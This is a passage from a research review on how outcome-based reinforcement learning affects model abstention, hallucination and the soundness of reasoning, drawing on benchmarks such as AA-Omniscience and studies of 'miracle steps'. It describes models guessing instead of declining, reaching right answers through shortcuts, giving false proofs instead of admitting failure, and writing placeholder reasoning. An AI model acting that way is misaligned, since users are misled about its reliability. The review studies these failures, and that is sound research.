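The reward can favour refusing problems that have answers. Suppose the model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at q, and would solve it with probability p if it has an answer. The expected reward is q for refusing and (1 − q) × p for answering. If q is 10%, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 11%. At 50%, it does unless the model is certain of solving the problem if it has an answer. Consistent with this, when half the training data were unanswerable, average accuracy on ordinary problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama. Faulty rewrites add to the problem, because the model is then rewarded for refusing a question that has an answer.

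The effect also carried over to SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 0.09 of these questions after standard training and 0.99 after mixed training. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But a model that refused every factual question would also score close to 1, and the tests can't rule this out because all of their answerable questions were mathematical. The mixed reward also doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance on answerable problems, since refusing one receives no more reward than answering it wrongly.

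### Which stage of training reduces abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, combining 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing context or no known answer. A typical question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and often gave a definite answer even when their chain of thought expressed uncertainty.

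Both models behind that figure (s1.1 and a Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1) learned by imitating written reasoning, so it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the checkpoints and found that the RLVR stage lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer. Post-training as a whole raised that share, except for questions with missing context. The comparison covers only one family of models, and small differences between stages are uncertain because the language model that judged whether a response counted as declining was right 88% of the time.

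*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and also attributes worse abstention to the reasoning training. The models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, apparently trying to solve them. They may have had the information they needed to stop, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but still fail to decline. Using their predictor, Fan and colleagues also found good information about mistakes inside a GRPO model, which suggests that the problem is often the decision to answer.

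### The dispute over factual questions

Two studies of hallucination on factual questions appear to reach opposite conclusions. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that models hallucinated far more after reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found more hallucination only when developers had used either supervised fine-tuning on reasoning or reinforcement learning, but not both. Models that had both, in that order, did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. The two studies' results conflict even for the same pair of models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

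| | Li and Ng | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 6: two involve large-scale reinforcement learning, four involve distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 12: four with both stages, three with reinforcement learning only, five with supervised training only |
| Tests | TruthfulQA and HalluQA (free answers), HaluEval (choosing the factual answer from two) | SimpleQA and TriviaQA (recalling facts) |
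| Measure | Share of untruthful answers or wrong choices | Share of right answers |
| From DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | More hallucination | SimpleQA 23.8% → 28.5%, TriviaQA 76.8% → 79.0% |

Differences in measurement explain much of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, so declining counts as badly as inventing an answer. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had declined 40% of the SimpleQA questions and R1 only 5%. With the accuracies in the table, the share of wrong answers would have risen from about 36% to 67%, but the study would still have recorded an improvement. These abstention rates are hypothetical but consistent with the published accuracies. TruthfulQA, by contrast, normally counts a non-answer as truthful, so a model that stops declining can lose points.

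Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Both compare DeepSeek-R1 with the chat version of V3, but R1 was trained from V3's base model. Four of Li and Ng's six pairs involve distillation, so their main result is largely about imitating long reasoning. In the group with both training stages, Yao and colleagues compare Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on and off, which tests the use of reasoning rather than the training that produced it. Models with both stages are also mostly companies' flagships, which may have had better data and more general training.

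Reinforcement learning alone can lower factual accuracy, but the drop may have little to do with guessing. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero scored 15.5% on TriviaQA, compared with 45.4% for its base model. Yao and colleagues link such drops to models that repeat the same flawed line of thought or give a final answer that doesn't match their reasoning. A model with these faults would do worse on factual questions however the test scored "I don't know".

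Li and Ng also offer three theorems to explain why rewarding only correct answers would cause hallucination, but these are less convincing than their measurements. The first concerns the variance of the training signal, which they put at p(1 − p) times a constant when the model is right with probability p. They say this variance is extremely high for small p, but it approaches zero as p does, and is large only relative to the average signal. The second theorem is that a model must keep its outputs varied to find right answers. This is a condition for successful exploration, and it is hard to reconcile with the rise in token probabilities that Ma and colleagues measured during GRPO. The third is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. This is correct and could explain why some confident errors survive training, but it doesn't show that training creates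 them.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the effect of complete pipelines as debated. The Tülu 3 comparison comes closest to a test, because its RLVR stage follows supervised training. That RLVR stage reduced abstention. A complete pipeline may well help a model recall more facts and also make it answer more of the questions it should decline, which would raise both accuracy and the number of false answers.

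### Putting the penalty into training

If the reward causes the guessing, a penalty for errors should reduce it. Mohamadi and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, and trained separate models with different values of L. Their first task was a logic puzzle in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. With L = 0, Qwen3-1.7B answered nearly everything and was wrong about 15% of the time. With L between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined 60–95% of the hard puzzles but far fewer of the easy ones.

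When Qwen3.5-4B was trained on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, a penalty of L = 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only about one point, to 87.6%. With L = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and solved only about 63%. Compared with the smaller penalty, the larger one therefore reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points but right answers by about 25 points.

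Other teams have also succeeded by rewarding abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations in models of up to 32 billion parameters. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model refused unanswerable questions more often than a 32-billion-parameter model that was only given examples in its prompt. These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning in itself makes models unwilling to decline.

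Penalising a model for answering can fail to teach it when to decline if it never declines during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that if every sampled response to a question is an answer, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally. Subtracting the group's average reward then cancels the penalty, so the model learns nothing about when to decline. The paper's reinforcement-learning results, from one model family and three runs, were inconclusive. A separate selector that decided which finished answers to show did better.

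Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model decline too often. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, where it was right about 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering everything and declining everything score the same on average if the penalty L is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. The table shows how the model behaved on held-out problems after 100 training steps with different penalties, two of which had two runs.

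| L | Confidence needed to answer | Share of problems declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

As L rose, the model went from answering nearly everything to declining nearly everything, including problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If it had applied the threshold to each problem separately, it would have declined gradually more. With L = 2.9, close to the worked example of L = 3, it kept answering because training raised its accuracy above 75% within 40 steps. It declined 11% of the problems it had found hard and 1% of the rest, so it had learned to tell them apart to some extent, but its average accuracy affected its decisions more than its chances of solving the problem at hand.

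Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar collapse into declining everything at L = 20. At L = 10, their model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. Some of the collapse that Bottman and Oblomkov saw might therefore have been temporary. But in both of their runs at the highest penalty, the model had stopped producing answers, so the reward had nothing to reinforce.

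Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with penalties that varied from prompt to prompt, and told it the penalty each time. This is similar to using an open rubric in both training and testing. The model declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but the effect was weak, and the model did not match those they had trained separately for each penalty.

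## Do the most accurate current models make more confident errors?

Most of the training experiments so far used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Commercial models are usually far larger, and outsiders can test only the finished models. The most accurate of them can look reliable or unreliable depending on how the tester counts errors.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge that counts wrong answers separately from refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy for current models. For example, the correct answer to a question about the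 heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong.

Models answer without search tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades the responses. The test doesn't measure confidence directly, so a model's errors are confident only in the sense that it answered when it should have declined.

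Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + declined)

A net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a penalty of L = 1 for each error. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

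### Why the rate can stay high while errors fall

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not answer correctly. At launch, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 0.61 × 0.81, or about 49%, of all questions wrongly. A model with an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70% would answer 0.32 × 0.70, or about 22%, wrongly. It would make less than half as many errors, although its hallucination rate would be only 11 percentage points lower.

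Learning new facts can raise a model's hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and declined questions combined. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, the rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, although it still makes the same ten errors.

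### From November 2025 to late 2026

The table below combines the launch results with two later sets. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026). Those for Claude Fable 5.2 are from Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These imply that the model answered 12% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 57%. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

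| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

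GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, a year ago. Fable 5.2 has the highest now. It makes far fewer errors than either, and less than a third as many as Grok 4, although its hallucination rate is similar to Grok 4's.

Fable 5.2 still makes more errors than the most cautious current models. On the current version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium reasoning effort) both have hallucination rates of 4%. Whatever their accuracy, each gets at most 4% of all questions wrong, so Fable 5.2 makes at least about three times as many errors as either.

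But a low rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates at launch because it declined so often, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current page, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to stay within its limits. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little has to estimate its confidence in an answer.

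The version change complicates comparisons over time. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Net scores fell by two points on average, so an easier test doesn't explain the improvement since launch. But Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one. Faulty questions may partly explain the difference, because when a model rarely makes mistakes, answers wrongly marked as errors can be a large share of its total errors.

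### When more accuracy comes with more errors

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, tested on the same version, had almost equal net scores of 43 and 42. Astra's share of correct answers was 13 percentage points higher than Argon's, and its share of wrong answers was about 11 points higher. Astra is clearly better if errors carry no penalty, but with a penalty of L = 3 it would score about 6 and Argon about 28. Which model a user should prefer depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be, so a lawyer checking a citation might choose differently from someone collecting ideas for a quiz.

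Argon's caution may have lowered its accuracy, which was five points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models presumably differ in many other ways.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This is a step towards the reform that Kalai and colleagues wanted, in which the main benchmarks penalise wrong answers. But because the index uses the hallucination rate, it has the same flaw. If a model with Fable 5.2's results learned the answers to some questions it had been declining, and this raised its accuracy by one percentage point, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy but lose 0.14 for its higher hallucination rate.

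### OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025

Much of the concern that reasoning models hallucinate more goes back to OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the older o1 had a hallucination rate of 16% and an accuracy of 47%. The figures were 33% and 59% for o3, and 48% and 36% for o4-mini. These hallucination rates appear to be shares of all questions, unlike those of Artificial Analysis.

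OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more right ones and more wrong ones. This is consistent with the results, in which o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. But o4-mini, the smaller model, gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones than o1, so more frequent guessing can't be the whole explanation.

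A later comparison on SimpleQA shows how little accuracy a model can gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a newer model, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model attempted about twice as many questions, but its accuracy was only two percentage points higher.

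GPT-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model, so reasoning training doesn't have to produce a model that almost never declines to answer. But this caution didn't hold for every model in its family or on every test. GPT-5's 81% rate on AA-Omniscience came a few months later, on a test whose prompt told it to decline when unsure.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If training has taught a model to pursue the wrong target, it should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, measured whether models do. They compared repeated attempts at the same task and split the error into two parts:

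error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error that remains when a model's attempts are averaged. Variance is the spread between attempts. The researchers call variance's share of the total error incoherence. For example, a model might answer the same four-option question many times. If it always picks the same wrong option, incoherence is 0. If it picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, incoherence is 0.6 when error is measured as squared distance from the right answer.

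The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all from 2025 or earlier, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations. On every task, incoherence increased with the length of the reasoning. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the increase, because incoherence also rose sharply when a model reasoned for longer than its median on a given problem. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks. On hard tasks, greater size either made no difference or made errors less consistent.

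In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so the larger ones had learned the goal better than they had learned to reach it reliably.

These results count against the view that failures on long, hard tasks come mainly from pursuing the wrong target. A model that had learned a trick for fooling its checker would presumably use it repeatedly, and the resulting errors would count as bias. But incoherence is the proportion of error that is inconsistent, so it can rise when inconsistent errors become more common, even if systematic errors stay just as common.

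The method can also miss a systematic cause when the wrong answers vary. Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. The chatbot gave an answer every time rather than abstaining, which is the behaviour that right-or-wrong scoring rewards. Because the titles differed, splitting the errors by answer would attribute much of this error to variance even if the proxy had caused the guessing.

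Inconsistent errors are easier to catch than consistent ones. A user who asks the chatbot three times and gets three different titles has reason to doubt them, and if confidence is measured by agreement between answers, the chatbot was not confident at all. A user who asks once sees a single definite answer and gets no such warning. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several samples reduced incoherence, as theory predicts, but voting cannot remove a mistake that a model makes every time. They conclude that reward hacking and badly specified training goals, which produce bias, deserve relatively more attention than the danger of a model coherently pursuing a goal that nobody trained into it.

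### Errors on easy questions

Models also make inconsistent errors on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 such prompts. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions.

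The team tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96–98% of single attempts and, given four tries, succeeded on every family. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the versions in a family, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between success within four tries and consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

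Independent errors would explain part of such a drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The results suggest that the leading models can do these tasks but sometimes fail, which looks more like random variation than a learned wrong answer.

The exam is weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general, because it includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four attempts, and where a failure would seem absurd to a reader. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Misread pictures are more likely to reflect weak perception than a reward for guessing. The main measures depend only on whether the answers were right, so they don't show how sure the models were.

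### Training that outsiders can't see

A single model's hallucination rate may depend on how long it is allowed to reason. According to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, the rate rose from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but Artificial Analysis' results page lists Carbon at 4% with medium reasoning effort. The higher figure is probably for high effort, the setting used in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). If so, the same model gives a wrong answer instead of declining almost three times as often when it reasons for longer, with no change in its training.

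Differences between models are even harder to trace to optimisation pressure, because developers don't publish how heavily they trained each model or which rewards they used. Fable 5.2 may be more accurate than Argon because it is larger or learned more facts in pretraining. Argon may decline to answer more often because Google rewarded abstention, penalised errors, or fine-tuned it on refusals. Heavy training on outcome rewards could have made either model more willing to guess, and later training could have reversed this.

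A comparison of released models could therefore show accuracy and hallucination rising together even if reinforcement learning had no effect on guessing, or falling together even if it made guessing worse. Testing the effect requires checkpoints of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 comparison was informative because it used them. Only the developers have these checkpoints for the leading commercial models.

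## Does a correct answer mean the written reasoning led to it?

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, the right answer by an invalid method. Language models also reach right answers through unsound steps, and a reward based only on the final answer scores these solutions as fully correct. A solution's steps can also all be valid even though the model would have given the same answer without them, a failure that no grader would notice.

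### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model to solve the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. With outcome-based feedback, the model started from five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and learned from those that reached the right answer. Process-based feedback covers the steps of a solution. In its simplest version, the model learned to imitate about 7,000 solutions written by people.

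At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was either the most common one or the one in a solution selected by a reward model. For each model, annotators then looked for major mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers. The lower end of each range in the table counts a solution as faulty only if both annotators found a mistake, and the upper end counts it if either did.

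| What the model learned from | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
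| Human solutions, then reward model's scores | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the one trained on final answers made more faulty steps by either count. One of its solutions included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. The annotators disagreed so often that the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap may also reflect the benefit of seeing thousands of good solutions more than any harm from outcome feedback. The third row is a better test of harm because that model had already been trained to imitate people before it received outcome training. The added training barely changed its rate of faulty steps.

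The reward model in these experiments was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and the answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a network can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. Training against this reward model produced much sounder reasoning than training on final answers, so an imperfect learned reward model can be a better proxy than an exact answer checker. The researchers caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

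### When outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning as a side effect. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound attempt. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

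sound attempts: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound attempts: −p(α − β)/σ

If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to give the right answer (α > β), training favours sound attempts on average. For example, suppose 30% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts get the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. The average advantage is then about 0.70 for sound attempts and −0.30 for unsound ones.

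But the average for unsound attempts can conceal a successful shortcut. The table splits the unsound attempts in this example into two groups.

| Attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Shortcut that always works | 10% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Other unsound | 60% | 30% | −0.50 |

The theorem's assumption still holds, but the shortcut gets the largest advantage. An outcome reward therefore favours the method that reaches the right answer most reliably, and that method is sound reasoning only if no shortcut is more reliable. Wen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce biases that happen to give right answers.

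Their experiments support a weaker version of the claim. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The original model caught up as the number of attempts grew when only the answer counted, but the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when the reasoning also had to be sound. This advantage was less clear on easier mathematics problems and absent on a set that included many physics problems.

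They also repeated the training and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model nearly always answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flaws. GRPO
 gives a model almost nothing to learn from questions it nearly always gets right. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and they manually checked some of the hardest problems, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

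### Sudden right answers

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning from a Qwen3-4B model trained on outcome rewards. In 34 of the 131 cases they classified, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. This was the most common flaw. In 21 cases, the model tested a few examples and declared a general rule. Another 21 contained what they call miracle steps, where the correct result suddenly appears after confused or invalid working.

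To find out where these results came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. On AIME problems, whose answers run from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. They think the model had probably memorised some answers in pretraining. The test shows that the model could often produce the answer without reasoning, but not that it did so when it wrote the flawed solution.

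More capable models made the same kinds of error. Of 32 questions, GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through unsound reasoning, while o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through unsound reasoning. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning.

The proposed remedy is a reward model that grades the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound, correct solution among 1,024 attempts was 26.7% with outcome rewards and 62.6% with rubric rewards. Miracle steps fell by 71%. But the rubric grader is also a learned model, so stronger optimisation might produce unsound solutions that it scores highly.

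### People grading whole solutions

Solvers can often guess the answer to an olympiad problem, so a correct answer can come without sound reasoning. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked to find all functions satisfying an equation. It tried simple forms, found that f(x) = kx works, and stopped without showing that no other function does. For the paper, seven experts graded five early reasoning models on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On problems with a final answer, DeepSeek R1 got 63% right, but none of those correct answers came with a fully correct solution. The highest share of correct answers with fully correct solutions was 14%, for o3-mini.

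Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, tested two models trained on outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on a wider range of problems. Mathematics graduate students graded solutions to 146 problems. Of these solutions, 80.1% had the right answer and 39.7% had sound reasoning, so about half of the right answers were properly supported. The share was 54% on problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and zero on IMO problems. The grading standard was strict, since one logical gap or invalid operation made the whole solution unsound.

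The paper also warns that such flaws can spread through training data. According to its text, 57.7% of sampled solutions from OpenMathReasoning, a public training set, contain flaws. But its results give 57.7% as the share of correct answers to those problems that were accompanied by sound reasoning, so the true rate of flaws may be lower.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they support their answers. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with olympiad experience grade more than 5,000 proofs. On problems with a final answer, such as a number, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy when the accompanying proof also had to be valid, while o3 lost almost 30%.

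Across the corpus, models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. All but five of these admissions came from o3, the model with the larger gap, but even o3 gave a false proof more often than it admitted failure.

None of these three studies graded the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They show that right answers were a poor guide to sound reasoning in early and mid-2025, but they can't show that outcome rewards made the reasoning worse. The experiments by Wen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' reasoning may have been less sound before reinforcement learning.

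### From graded proofs to machine-checked proofs

Automatic graders have made it easier to reward the argument as well as the answer. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the majority of five GPT-5 judgements matched human verdicts on proofs 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. Most models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs, which is a problem for any method that relies on self-checking.

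*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with human scores at 0.93 or higher. That shows the grader can rank models, but the paper still recommends that humans check individual proofs.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained in this way. A verifier looks for faults in each proof, and a second check filters out any that aren't real. Training rewards the model for the quality of its proofs and encourages it to find and fix its mistakes before it finishes. The developers also use more computation to label proofs that are hard to verify, then train the verifier on those labels so that it can keep up with the model.

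Models' proofs have improved much since the early studies. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 IMO, giving 7 points for a complete proof and none if an essential step was missing. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, whereas the best model that Mahdavi and colleagues tested in early 2025 fully solved 3.8% of its shortlist problems. The weaker models in the 2026 test did not solve Problem 3 in any of 18 runs. Current training therefore doesn't inevitably produce unsound olympiad reasoning, but Anthropic's rewards are not public, so the result can't be credited to process feedback.

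Lean, a proof-checking language, goes further and accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. In 2025, models were still far better at writing proofs in ordinary prose than in formal languages like Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of undergraduate competition problems, while the best formal model solved less than 19% of the benchmark those problems came from. Seed-Prover, which could use tools and make repeated attempts, had already reached 50%. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that by mid-2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus was using Lean to guide and verify a model's work.

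When Lean accepts a proof, a reader doesn't need to check it for unsound steps, provided that the formal statement matches the intended problem. But Lean checks only the finished proof, not the chain of thought before it. A reward for passing Lean is still an outcome reward, so earning it doesn't show whether the model needed its written reasoning to find the proof. Most everyday questions also have no formal proof to check.

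### Two tests of written reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures that do look at the chain of thought. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the chain after each token and makes the model answer at once:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), for k from 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, p_k is the probability that the model assigns to its eventual answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is that probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_k and p_T, which is zero if they are equal and reaches its maximum, log 2, if one is 0 and the other is 1.

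Suppose the full chain gives the answer a probability of 95%. If the probability was 90% at the start and stayed there until the end, CIR is about 0.005 in natural logarithms. If it was 10% for the first half of the chain and 95% afterwards, CIR is about 0.22. If the jump came after only a tenth of the chain, CIR is about 0.04. A low score can therefore mean that the model decided early in its reasoning rather than ignored the reasoning altogether.

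Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether the text is complete enough for someone else to use. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to a separate model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the separate model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

For the sum of 3/4 and 1/6, "9/12 plus 2/12" would be sufficient, but "find a common denominator and add" would not, because a reader couldn't recover the fractions from it. As written, the formula would also give a score of 1 if the separate model twice replied that it had found no answer. The researchers presumably exclude this case, since they interpret scores near zero as a sign of vague reasoning.

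### Training on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that a program can score, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. Causal importance (CIR) fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Scores that started high tended to stay high.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved less, sufficiency usually fell. On the sudoku task, for example, the trained model wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, then gave its answer. On another number puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder in its instructions.

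As a control, the researchers tested whether the models needed to reason in writing by training new models on the same tasks to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models scored about five points higher on average than the models trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

The control makes the low scores much more convincing, because removing the chain should have hurt the model's performance if the first few words were essential. The results suggest that outcome rewards improve written reasoning when the model needs it to get the answer. When the model can learn to produce the answer directly, the reward does not encourage useful written reasoning.

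### Restoring useful reasoning

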